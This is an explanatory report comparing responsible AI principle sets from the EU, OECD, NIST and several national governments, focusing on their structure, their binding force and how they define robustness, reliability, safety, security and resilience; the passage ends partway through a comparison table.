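# Responsible AI principle sets compared: how they are built and how they treat robustness and safety

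## What responsible AI principle sets are

A responsible AI principle set is a published list of values or properties that AI systems, or the people who build and use them, should satisfy. It usually has five to ten entries, each with a heading such as "fairness" or "transparency" and a sentence or paragraph of explanation. Nearly every list has an entry for safety, security or robustness. *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) are typical. They have eight headings, including "Reliability and safety", where the Australian Government states that AI systems should "reliably operate in accordance with their intended purpose". Some issuers write "trustworthy AI" or "ethical AI" instead of "responsible AI", and the labels are nearly interchangeable.

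Governments issue many of these lists, usually through a ministry for industry or technology. International bodies also issue them, including the OECD, whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies; UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency; and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Google and Microsoft both published lists in 2018, and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has its own. The issuer largely determines who has a reason to comply. A company can discipline staff who ignore its principles, and a government can instruct its departments. The OECD has no such authority over software developers, so it has to work through the governments that sign up.

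### Laws, standards and risk frameworks

Unlike laws, responsible AI principle sets normally create no duties that a court or regulator can enforce. The five OECD principles, for example, are part of a Recommendation, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). OECD Decisions bind member countries, but Recommendations "are not legally binding". They are a political commitment, and governments that adhere to them are expected to do their best to follow them. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced a new national list of principles in August 2026, which it meant as a common reference without binding force, according to Lee's *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (2026). In Lee's *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026), experts said the list was closer to a broad declaration of values than to enforceable rules.

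The wording of a set of principles is a poor guide to whether it is binding. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*, a side-by-side list of principles from around the world by an Australian legal advisory body, includes the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. The convention's headings, such as dignity, transparency, accountability, reliability and safe innovation, could appear in any voluntary set, but the convention is a treaty that binds each state that ratifies it.

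Technical standards are more precise than principles but not much more binding. A standard sets out how to make, test or measure something, ideally in enough detail that two laboratories following it get comparable results. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft circulated jointly by two international standards bodies, describes how to use statistical methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, customer or contract requires it.

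A risk management framework is a procedure an organisation uses to find out what could go wrong, judge how bad that would be, and decide what to do. The best-known example for AI is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. It also lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe" and "secure and resilient", so it is both a principle set and a risk framework.

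When a hospital buys software to read chest X-rays, a responsible AI principle gives the hospital and its supplier the goal of robust software but doesn't specify how robust it must be. A standard would specify how to measure the loss of accuracy when the images come from an older scanner. Following a risk framework, the hospital would put a named person in charge of that problem and decide in advance how much loss would make it switch the software off. A law could forbid the supplier to sell the software without evidence of such tests, and set a fine for trying to.

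### From the first lists to late 2026

The current wave of lists began in 2016. That April, Japan's communications minister proposed principles for AI research to the other G7 countries, and in December the IEEE released the first draft of its *Ethically Aligned Design*. In January 2017, researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, produced 23 principles, some of them about AI far more capable than any that existed then. Companies followed with their own lists, including Google, which wrote one in June 2018 after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military.

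In 2019 governments became the main authors. On 8 April the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, presented the EU guidelines. Its first draft had received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The OECD Council adopted its Recommendation, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, on 22 May, and a month later the G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. Japan, China and Australia all issued national lists the same year. The OECD's wording spread especially widely. Brazil's national AI strategy, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission records it, has an entry for "robustness, security and safety", the exact wording of the OECD heading.

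The lists then had different fates. The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions the guidelines in a recital, an explanatory part of the law that creates no duties of its own. Canada's government planned to include six principles in a bill, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The same six remain in a voluntary code for companies that work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI opened with eight principles, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

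Australia replaced one voluntary text with another. Its government now describes the eight ethics principles in the past tense and directs businesses to its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, published in October 2025, which condenses an intermediate list of ten "guardrails" into six practices. In *Australia launches new AI guidance*, the law firm White & Case thought the change cast doubt on the mandatory guardrails the government had proposed earlier.

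South Korea and Japan each have both an AI law and a voluntary set of principles. South Korea's new principles replace guidelines from 2020 and came out seven months after its AI Basic Act took effect. Japan has had an AI law since May 2025, and in November 2026 a government panel outlined amendments that would add penalties to it, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The accompanying AI Guidelines for Business remain voluntary. Two ministries have begun revising them to take account of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and the new version is due in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026).

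NIST is also revising its framework. On 9 December 2026 it released a draft of version 2.0, renamed the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework (NIST, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the framework's scope has not narrowed. gHale (2026) reported in *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* that the draft keeps the four functions and their 72 subcategories, remains voluntary, and gives more attention to generative AI and agents. Comments close on 8 February 2027, and version 1.0 remains in effect until NIST issues a final text.

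None of the eleven sets in the table carries a penalty of its own. They are also meant for different audiences. The British government wrote its five principles for existing regulators to apply within their own fields, so strictly speaking a company cannot breach them.

| Set | Issuer | Year | Latest version | Addressee | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | High-Level Expert Group on AI | 2019 | 2019 text; ALTAI self-assessment questionnaire, 2020 | Developers, deployers and users | None |
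| OECD principles | OECD Council | 2019 | May 2024 revision | Adhering governments; all who develop, deploy or operate AI | Political commitment only |
| NIST framework | NIST (US) | 2023 | 1.0; draft 2.0 of December 2026 | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Voluntary |
| Australia: AI Ethics Principles | Industry department | 2019 | Guidance for AI Adoption, 2025 | Businesses and governments | Voluntary |
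| UK: five cross-sector principles | Science and technology department | 2023 | Guidance for regulators, 2024 | Existing regulators | Non-statutory |
| Canada: six principles of the AI and Data Act | Industry department | 2023 | Voluntary code on generative AI, 2023 | Companies that develop or manage AI | Voluntary; the bill lapsed |
| Japan: Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Cabinet Office council | 2019 | AI Guidelines for Business, from 2024; update due March 2027 | Developers, providers and business users | Voluntary |
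| Singapore: Model AI Governance Framework | Media and data protection authorities | 2019 | Second edition, 2020; companions on generative AI (2024) and agents (2026) | Companies that deploy AI | Voluntary |
| South Korea: AI ethics principles | Ministry of Science and ICT | 2020 | August 2026 | Developers, providers, users, public agencies, civil society | Nonbinding |
| China: Governance Principles for New Generation AI | Expert committee under the science ministry | 2019 | Ethical Norms, 2021; AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | All who develop, manage, supply or use AI | Nonbinding; separate regulations bind |
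| India: Principles for Responsible AI | NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute | 2021 | AI Governance Guidelines of the IT ministry, 2025 | Government and industry | Voluntary |

### Five words for safety

Robustness, reliability, safety, security and resilience are different properties, and a system can have one without another. But people tend to use the words interchangeably in ordinary speech, and principle sets often put two or three of them under one heading.

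**Robustness** is a system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change, including under attack. An image classifier that reads road signs in sunshine but fails in fog is not robust, nor is one that misreads a stop sign after someone puts a few stickers on it. Robustness depends on how much performance drops, so a classifier that reads 99% of signs correctly in sunshine and 60% in fog is less robust than one that reads 85% and 83%, even though the first is more accurate in sunshine.

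**Reliability** means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. A camera in a parcel depot that reads address labels under the same lamps for a year without a stoppage is reliable. In an open loading bay, where rain smears the labels, the same camera may misread a third of them. It is reliable under the depot's conditions, but it is not robust. The definition also assumes that someone has written down what "as required" means. That is easy for a label reader but much harder for a general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks and which customers use in ways its maker did not foresee.

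**Safety** means not causing unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. A system can be reliable and robust without being safe. A robot lawnmower might cut the grass every day, wet or dry, on flat ground or on a slope, and still maim a child because it has no sensor to stop the blade when it touches a foot. A mower that doesn't start is safe but useless. Shutting down is not always safe, though, since a program that monitors a patient's heartbeat does harm by stopping. Somebody also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, because measurement cannot settle that.

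**Security** is the protection of a system and its data against deliberate attack, theft or tampering. A doorbell camera may recognise the family in any weather but still have its factory password. A stranger who logs in can watch the house for months, and the intrusion would not show up in accuracy tests because the camera works as it did before. Conversely, a sign classifier on a locked computer with no network connection is hard to tamper with but can still fail in fog.

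**Resilience** is the ability to return to normal operation after something goes wrong. If a power cut takes down the software that assigns a taxi company's drivers, a resilient system will be running again from a backup within minutes. A system that crashes every Friday night but always recovers in ten seconds is resilient but not reliable. Another might run for years without trouble but take a week to restore after its first serious fault.

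In practice, these categories overlap. The stickers on the stop sign are a deliberate attack, which suggests a security problem, but the attacker never touches the computer or its data, and the classifier fails because it isn't robust. Issuers classify such cases differently. A technical specification by ISO/IEC (2024) puts robustness among the attributes of reliability, next to fault tolerance and recoverability, and lists security separately. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) pairs "secure" with "resilient" as a single characteristic. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group, explains that pair as resistance to cyberattacks and to unexpected inputs or load, though most engineers would call handling unexpected inputs robustness. A supplier could therefore call its product resilient because it has good backups or because it handles unexpected inputs, and cite a published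 definition for either claim.

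## How a principle set is built

Writing a principle set requires turning values that almost everyone accepts into instructions that somebody can follow. Some issuers publish only headings, while others add several layers of detail. Of the three most influential texts, the EU guidelines have the most layers.

### From rights to questions

The EU guidelines start from the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter and in international human rights law. From these the expert group derived four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, a term that covers both systems people can understand and people who answer for them. Below the principles are seven requirements, then 23 sub-requirements, then a list of questions for those who build or deploy a system. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*,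 describes this structure from the inside, having coordinated the group for the European Commission. One path through it leads from human dignity to robustness:

| Layer | Entries in the layer | Entry on this path |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | 5 families of rights | Respect for human dignity |
| Ethical principles | 4 | Prevention of harm |
| Requirements | 7 | Technical robustness and safety |
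| Sub-requirements | 23 | Resilience to attack and security; fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; reliability and reproducibility |
| Assessment list | Questions under each requirement | Questions about robustness and safety |

The reasoning starts from the intrinsic worth of every person. Respecting that worth includes protecting people's physical integrity, so AI systems should not injure them. A system whose designers meant well can still injure someone, for example if an attacker feeds it false data or if it breaks down and nothing takes over, so it also has to be technically robust. The four sub-requirements cover different ways it could fail.

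Each step narrows the topic, but none sets a numerical requirement. The steps end at "accuracy" without an error rate, which would be hard to set because the same text covers software that recommends songs and software that recommends medical treatment. The steps are also not strict deductions. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, acknowledge that the order from rights to principles to values only appears linear, and that values often come first.

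The changes between that draft and the final text show how much freedom the drafters had. The draft had five principles, including beneficence ("do good"), which is not among the final four. The group also merged eight of the draft's ten requirements into four pairs: robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, human oversight with human autonomy, and non-discrimination with accessible design. It then added societal and environmental wellbeing, which made seven requirements. Safety lost its own heading even though the rights at the top had not changed.

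Robustness also appears outside this path. According to the European Commission's summary, the guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. As a requirement derived from the prevention of harm, robustness matters in proportion to the injury a failure could cause. Because it is also part of the definition of trustworthy AI, it applies even to the song recommender.

### The OECD and NIST structures

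The OECD Recommendation has two lists. Its five principles apply to all "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life, from design to retirement. Its five recommendations apply to governments, which should invest in research, support shared data and computing infrastructure, adapt their regulation, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally. A government can do much of what the second list recommends, such as funding laboratories and retraining programmes, without any developer changing a product. The OECD Council instructed a committee to write practical guidance separately, and the Recommendation itself has no set of questions under either list.

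The NIST framework lists the characteristics of a system and sets out four functions for the organisation to carry out. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025) summarises the functions. Under "govern", the organisation builds risk management into its policies and culture. Under "map", it collects information about what could go wrong. Under "measure", it picks tools to assess and monitor those risks, and under "manage", it assigns resources to them.

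Each function applies to each characteristic. For a hospital with software that reads X-rays, applying "measure" to "secure and resilient" would mean timing how long the software takes to recover from a failure, and applying "manage" would mean paying for a backup. The framework is therefore more specific than the OECD principles about what an organisation should do, but no more specific about what result it should achieve. A hospital could work through all four functions and conclude that a two-day outage is acceptable.

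### Grounding, addressee and length

The EU group took its draft principles from AI4People, a research project that had sorted dozens of earlier AI principles under four headings from a medical ethics textbook: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The project then added a fifth, explicability. Medical ethics supplied a tested vocabulary, but most software developers, unlike doctors, don't see the people their work affects, have no ethics committee to consult and hold no licence they could lose.

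Courts enforce human rights, and the EU group argued that decades of applying fundamental rights in Europe would make its guidelines clearer and more predictable for users and investors. Risk management requires less agreement about values, because an organisation can start with what might go wrong in its own work. But the organisation then decides how much risk is acceptable, including risks that fall on other people.

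Whom a principle addresses also matters. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, which the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published in response to the EU draft, Loi asked whether the AI or the people behind it should be trustworthy. Under the final text, both should be, since the three components apply to the actors and processes involved in a system as well as to the technology. The OECD principles are less consistent. The entries on rights, transparency and accountability set out what "AI actors" should do. The entry on robustness sets out what properties "AI systems" should have and what "mechanisms" should be in place, but it doesn't assign responsibility for them. That responsibility appears in the accountability entry, under which actors answer for all the principles according to their roles. The OECD moved its text on traceability and risk management to that entry in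 2024.

The number of principles in a set says little about how detailed it is. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 guidelines. Microsoft's list covered six ethical topics in 75 words, or about 12 words per topic, while the first full edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* covered 18 in 108,092 words, or about 6,000 per topic. Short lists are easier to remember, but issuers merge topics to keep them short. A company that has encrypted its data can then claim to follow a principle such as "safety and security" without having tested whether its product hurts anyone.

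### When two principles conflict

Most issuers don't rank their principles. The EU group listed its ten draft requirements alphabetically to stress that all were equally important, and the OECD describes its five principles as complementary and asks readers to consider them as a whole. This works until two principles conflict. The EU draft gives two examples of such conflicts. Correcting bias may require personal data that privacy rules protect, and "transparency can open the door to misuse".

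Suppose a company sells banks a model that detects forged passports. A rejected applicant wants to know why. Researchers want to check whether the model rejects genuine passports from some countries more often than from others. Under the OECD's transparency principle, developers should explain the factors and logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful", and should enable the people it harms to challenge it. Publishing the whole model would help both the applicant and the researchers, but it would also let a forger try thousands of variants of a fake passport on a home computer and take to the bank only one that passes. The robustness principle covers foreseeable misuse, so it favours keeping the model secret.

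The company can reduce the conflict, but not remove it entirely, by giving different people different information. The applicant gets a reason and a human review, outside auditors test the full model under a confidentiality agreement, and the public sees the error rates for each country's passports. Telling an honest applicant that the hologram seems two millimetres too low would also show a forger what to fix, but saying only that the document failed a check leaves the applicant little to challenge. The phrase "where feasible and useful" allows either choice, so two competitors could make opposite choices and both say they follow the OECD principles.

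Ranking the principles would settle this case but cause problems in others. If security always came first, a company could refuse any explanation by pointing to some conceivable attacker. The EU's draft guidelines said there was "no set way" to deal with such trade-offs. They advised going back to the rights in the EU treaties and the Charter, consulting an ethics expert, and documenting the choice. In the final guidelines, trade-offs became a sub-requirement of accountability. An organisation that follows the draft's advice will have a record for an auditor to examine, but the advice doesn't determine what the organisation should decide.

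Going back to rights helps somewhat, because human rights law has a method for resolving conflicts. A government that restricts a right such as privacy or free expression normally has to show that the restriction serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. By the same test, the passport company could withhold the details that a forger would use but not its error rates.

### Borrowing from human rights and business standards

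Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, argue that AI frameworks should borrow much more from human rights law. Human rights treaties already contain a broad list of possible harms to people, covering privacy, expression, discrimination, health, work and more, and courts and UN bodies have spent decades interpreting it. A company that checks its product against this list is less likely to overlook a type of harm than one that writes its own.

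The treaties were written for governments, however, so companies need a version they can apply. Allison-Hope and colleagues recommend the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. Neither is specific to AI, which they see as an advantage. A retailer or hospital that buys an AI system may already know these standards and could discuss risks with the developer in shared terms. A common method would also spare companies from meeting slightly different requirements in each country.

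The UN principles also give companies a way to set priorities, which unranked AI principles lack. Companies judge how severe a harm is by its scope (how many people it affects), its scale (how grave it is) and its remediability (whether it can be put right). A bank customer whose genuine passport fails the check can usually bring other papers to a branch, while a victim of identity theft may spend years undoing the damage. That favours keeping the model's details secret. If a border agency used the same model on asylum seekers, a wrongful rejection could be irreparable, and the case for disclosure would be much stronger.

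Allison-Hope and colleagues praise the 2024 revision of the OECD principles for referring to responsible business conduct, but note that the EU's AI Act and the 2023 NIST framework mention neither of the two standards. In 2024 the US State Department published a profile connecting the NIST framework to human rights, but has since archived it.

The evidence for the argument is professional experience. The experts included an insight if they repeated it whenever they gave advice, which shows what experienced advisers believe but not whether rights-based assessments catch more harms. Four of the five authors were affiliated with Google, and their preference for laws that regulate general processes over laws with detailed technical requirements would suit a large company. It would be less suited by their recommendations that risk assessments can end in a decision not to launch and that a product's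 benefits should not offset its harms. Borrowing from human rights only partly helps with robustness. The right to health can be used to identify whom a faulty X-ray reader injures, but someone still has to decide how many scans it may misread.

### Who wrote the texts

The OECD's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then turned the group's final document into a draft Recommendation and approved it in mid-March. Two months later, the OECD Council, which represents member governments, adopted it.

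In the EU group, the experts decided the final text. The Commission chose 52 people with links to 28 countries, 44% of them women, and they began work in June 2018. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn belonged to the EU group, said the members came from tech companies, NGOs and academia. The group published its draft that December, took comments for six weeks, and met representatives of the member states in January. The guidelines it published in April were its own and not an official Commission document.

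The choice of experts mattered because they controlled the text, and Smuha lists the group's composition among the challenges of the process. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, objected publicly in 2019 that it had too many industry representatives and too few ethicists, and that it had abandoned the "red lines" he had helped to draft.

The draft's section on critical concerns covered identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons, and included a note that the members had not agreed on how serious these were. A passage on artificial consciousness and self-improving general AI had been "highly controversial". According to Smuha, the comments from the public consultation were as divided as the group, with some readers finding the tone too negative and others too optimistic. The final text leaves the most disputed topics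 outside the seven requirements and discusses covert AI, the tracking of individuals, and autonomous weapons in a closing section of examples.

### Reviews that count principles

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents setting out AI principles and found that they converged on five: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. They classed safety and security under non-maleficence. In 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard sorted 36 documents into eight themes, one of which was "safety and security". Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents in 2023 and found 17 recurring principles.

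Hagendorff used a smaller sample and a stricter rule for counting topics. He searched Google and five academic databases for guidelines no more than five years old, and selected 21 that were comprehensive and internationally relevant. He counted a topic only if a document discussed it in at least a paragraph, except in very short lists. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21. "Safety, cybersecurity", which he treated as one topic, appeared in 15.

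Three of the six documents without it are reports by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The institute wrote at length about harm to people, but under other headings. Hagendorff also reported that none of the 21 discussed existential threats. That is hard to reconcile with the Asilomar principles, which are in his sample and include one on catastrophic and existential risks. Even careful counts like these depend on how the reader classifies each passage.

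Automated counts avoid that problem but have others. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, inspected more than 350 reports and websites, kept 100, and used text patterns to extract keywords. They found 521 occurrences of 33 keywords in 29 countries. Transparency was the most frequent keyword. The United States accounted for 167 of the occurrences, the United Kingdom for 53 and China for 27. These country totals partly reflect how many organisations in each country publish documents. The list of countries includes both Amsterdam and the Netherlands. The pattern for safety matches the letters "safe", so it would also count "safeguards", which appears in the South African entry.

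Counts of this kind show which topics issuers feel obliged to mention and which ones nearly all of them leave out. But they do not show that the issuers agree. Many documents copy one another, as when the G20 drew its principles from the OECD's, so several matching lists may reflect a single decision. Paraphrase can also hide a topic from the count. Gadekallu and colleagues, for example, leave "safe" out of their summary of the NIST characteristics, although it is on NIST's own list. And a keyword counts the same whether a document explains it at length or not at all. Hagendorff found technical explanations in only two of the 21 guidelines he reviewed, and even those explanations were sparse.

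People still draw strong conclusions from shared vocabulary. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the EU, OECD and British texts emphasise similar values, including robustness, and takes this as a sign of "a mature understanding of what trustworthy AI should embody". The same passage concedes that in healthcare and law it can be unclear what responsible design looks like in practice, especially in systems that lives depend on.

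## What robustness and safety mean in the major sets

The EU, OECD and British texts all contain the word "robust", but a supplier would have to do different work to follow each one. For example, a camera system that alerts lifeguards at a public pool when a swimmer seems to be drowning could fail in several ways. Glare from the evening sun might hide swimmers from the camera. A prankster might feed the system an old recording. The pool's owner might dismiss the lifeguards and rely on the camera alone. The system might also miss one drowning swimmer in twenty even when working normally. Each set mentions some of these failures, but few mention them all.

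### The EU requirement

Under the EU guidelines' requirement on technical robustness and safety, systems should reliably behave as intended, minimise unintentional harm and prevent unacceptable harm, even when their surroundings change or someone interacts with them adversarially. This general aim is followed by four parts, which PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection, also uses to organise its advice on personal data.

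The part on resilience to attack and security covers attacks on the data a model learns from, the model itself, and the hardware and software it runs on. It also covers abuse of a system that nobody has broken into. The pool camera's supplier would therefore have to consider that staff might use the footage to follow particular swimmers.

Under "fallback plan and general safety", a system needs a plan for when problems occur. The guidelines suggest switching from a statistical model to fixed rules, or asking a human operator before continuing. At the pool, the fallback could be a buzzer that alerts the lifeguards when the camera stops working. The guidelines tie the amount of protection to the size of the risk, so a drowning alarm needs more protection than a camera that counts visitors.

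Accuracy means making correct judgements. A system that cannot avoid occasional errors should indicate how likely they are. Accuracy matters most where the system directly affects human lives.

In their part on reliability and reproducibility, the EU guidelines call a system reliable if it works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations, which most engineers would call robustness. A supplier could show that its camera ran for a year without failure in one indoor pool, which would meet the usual definition of reliability but not the EU one. Reproducibility means that a system behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. It mainly helps investigators, who can replay the footage of an accident and see whether the alarm stays silent again.

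The power to overrule the system falls under a separate requirement, on human agency and oversight. The European Commission lists three forms of oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Roughly, a person approves each decision in the first, monitors the system and steps in when necessary in the second, and decides whether to use it at all in the third.

### The OECD clause and its 2024 revision

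Under OECD principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", AI systems should work appropriately "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions", and should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". For a pool-monitoring system, adverse conditions include glare on the water, and foreseeable misuse includes dismissing the lifeguards, especially if the supplier advertises lower staff costs.

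The clause's required result is much less definite than its list of conditions. "Unreasonable" allows some risk, but the OECD doesn't specify how much or who decides. If the camera misses one drowning swimmer in twenty and lifeguards alone miss two in twenty, the supplier could call the remaining risk reasonable, while the parents of a child it missed might disagree. Courts settle such arguments in negligence cases, but no court applies the OECD principles. The clause also doesn't mention accuracy, unless "function appropriately" includes it.

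The OECD revised the clause in May 2024. An OECD review for its ministers (OECD, 2024) had found the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" but in need of updates, particularly for generative AI. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) compares the old and new texts and shows that the OECD added security risks to the sentence on safety risks, moved two provisions out of principle 1.4 and put two new ones in.

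Under one of the new provisions, there should be mechanisms that let people override a system, repair it or take it out of service safely if it risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". A risk of harm is enough, so operators need not wait for an accident. "Undesired behaviour" need not involve any harm, although the OECD doesn't specify whose wishes count. The word "safely" matters because switching off the pool camera without telling lifeguards who have come to depend on it would create a new danger. Despite the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "as needed", this provision is the easiest part of principle 1.4 to check, because an inspector can ask the operator to turn the system off and watch what happens.

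The other new provision calls for mechanisms to "bolster information integrity", where technically feasible and with respect for freedom of expression. A label on AI-generated images would be one such mechanism. The provision fits oddly under this heading, because a text generator that reliably produces convincing fake news reports on request, in any language and despite spelling mistakes in the request, is robust in the engineering sense. Since 2024, "robustness, security and safety" has covered a system's effect on public debate as well as its performance.

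The OECD covers misuse more fully under principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, than under principle 1.4, on robustness. Principle 1.4 treats foreseeable misuse as one of the conditions a system must withstand. Principle 1.2 says that "AI actors" should put safeguards in place against uses outside the intended purpose and against both intentional and unintentional misuse. It is more demanding because it makes people responsible for addressing misuse and is not limited to foreseeable misuse, although the safeguards need only suit the context and the state of the art.

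The OECD moved its provisions on traceability (keeping records of data, processes and decisions) and risk management from the robustness principle to the accountability principle. The move makes no difference to a developer who follows all five principles, but a government that borrows only the robustness clause no longer gets any text on who is responsible. On the OECD's page *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the summary above the clause still includes the continual assessment and management of risks.

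The move also changed some statistics. Giardini and Fritz work on a database of digital regulation that matches 74 types of requirement in national AI rules to the OECD principles. When they adapted the matching to the new text, the share of requirements under accountability rose by 8 percent, apparently meaning percentage points, to 32 percent. The share under robustness, security and safety fell by 7 percent overall and by 19 percent in Canada. No country had changed its rules, so any figure for how much regulation is "about robustness" depends heavily on which principle risk management is counted under.

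In *Evolving with innovation*, a post about the update on its policy site, the OECD describes the principles as dealing with tangible risks, such as cybersecurity and misuse, rather than hypothetical scenarios. Robustness does not seem to have been governments' main focus, though. By January 2024, 41 of the governments that adhere to the Recommendation had a national AI strategy. The OECD's review lists growth, well-being, human-centred values, fairness, research and skills as the focus of most strategies, but does not include robustness.

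### NIST's definitions and its crosswalk

The NIST framework covers robustness and safety under three characteristics of trustworthy AI. One of them, "valid and reliable", is the base for the others and includes accuracy and robustness. NIST warns that these two can conflict. For example, a supplier that trains its pool camera on images of murky water and glare may find that the camera performs slightly worse in clear water.

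NIST takes the usual definition of robustness from an international vocabulary standard and adds that a system in an unexpected setting should still behave in ways that minimise potential harm to people. If a council moves the pool camera to a beach, NIST's definition doesn't require it to spot every swimmer in the surf, but it does require that the camera not show lifeguards a green light when it may have missed someone.

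For safety, NIST again borrows from the standard. A system should not, "under defined conditions", endanger life, health, property or the environment. This is stricter than the OECD clause because it makes no exception for reasonable risks, but weaker because it applies only under conditions that someone has to define. If the supplier of a pool-monitoring system defines them as a lit indoor pool with a lifeguard on duty, the definition excludes a drowning at an unstaffed pool, which the OECD clause would probably cover as foreseeable misuse.

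Resilience has two definitions within a few lines of each other. The broader one describes a system that withstands unexpected events, or keeps functioning and degrades gracefully when necessary, while the narrower one describes a system that returns to normal afterwards. A camera that shuts down for ten minutes in a thunderstorm and then restarts is resilient only in the narrower sense.

NIST is most specific on accuracy. It says measurements should consider false positives and false negatives, use realistic test data that represent the expected conditions, and include details of the test method. The pool's supplier would have to report both false alarms and missed swimmers, using footage from pools like the customer's. NIST leaves the acceptable number of each to human judgement.

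These characteristics do not exactly match the headings in other texts, so NIST made a table of equivalents called the *Crosswalk*. The table, an undated draft for comment, compares them with the OECD principles, the EU's AI Act as first proposed, a 2020 executive order on AI in the US government, and the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It matches the OECD's "robustness" to "valid and reliable", "safety" to "safe" and "security" to "secure and resilient". A company that has collected evidence for one text can use the table to see where that evidence might count towards another.

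But the table matches terms by label, and their contents differ. The OECD considers misuse in relation to robustness, security and safety alike, while NIST discusses it mainly under resilience. NIST found no equivalent for validation in the OECD principles themselves, so it cited the definition of a system's life cycle, which the OECD has since rewritten. To address such mismatches, the EU and the United States planned to work on "interoperable definitions" of robustness, safety and security, starting with a map of the terms in each other's documents. They set out this plan in the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022).

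### The national clauses

Britain's principle of "safety, security and robustness" comes from a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It calls for AI systems to function in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycle, and for risks to be continually identified, assessed and managed. This is almost word for word the OECD's one-line summary of principle 1.4, but it omits the detail beneath that summary, including misuse and adverse conditions. The omission makes some sense because the principle is for regulators, who are supposed to supply the detail for their own industries.

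Australia's "reliability and safety" principle is mainly about whether a system does what its makers intended. Its explanation adds that systems should be accurate and reproducible as appropriate, should not pose unreasonable safety risks, and should be monitored and tested. A separate principle, on privacy protection and security, covers attacks and abuse.

India's 2021 principle of safety and reliability also starts from intended performance. Unlike the others, it covers what should happen after unexpected harm. The people affected should have a way to complain and should receive care and compensation. This would help an injured swimmer's family more than a definition of robustness would, but it gives engineers little guidance.

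China's 2019 principles cover robustness and safety under the heading *anquan kekong*. *Kekong* means controllable. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so the heading does not distinguish accidents from attacks, and English translators have to choose one word. The text under the heading calls for better robustness and resistance to interference, and for the ability to assess and control AI safety. Under a separate principle, on harmony and friendliness, developers should avoid misuse, and abuse is prohibited.

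Japan's 2019 Social Principles address society as a whole. Their security principle acknowledges that, with the technology of the time, AI could not always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks. It recommends research and risk management, and it warns against depending on one or a few AI systems. For example, if every pool in a city bought the same camera, they would all have the same blind spot. No other clause here contains that warning. Japan's later AI Guidelines for Business put safety and security under separate headings.

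The two guiding principles of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric. The framework has no safety heading, but its explanation of "human-centric" includes people's safety. Robustness appears only in the practical advice that follows.

The table shows what each set mentions in its principles and their explanations. It leaves out separate practice guides and, for Singapore, the practical chapters. "Elsewhere" means the topic appears under a principle other than the one on robustness or safety. "Implied" means the set uses only a broader word, such as "security", "controllable" or "oversight".

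| Set | Attack | Changed conditions | Misuse | Fallback | Human override | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Elsewhere | Yes |
| OECD principles, 2024 text | Implied | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
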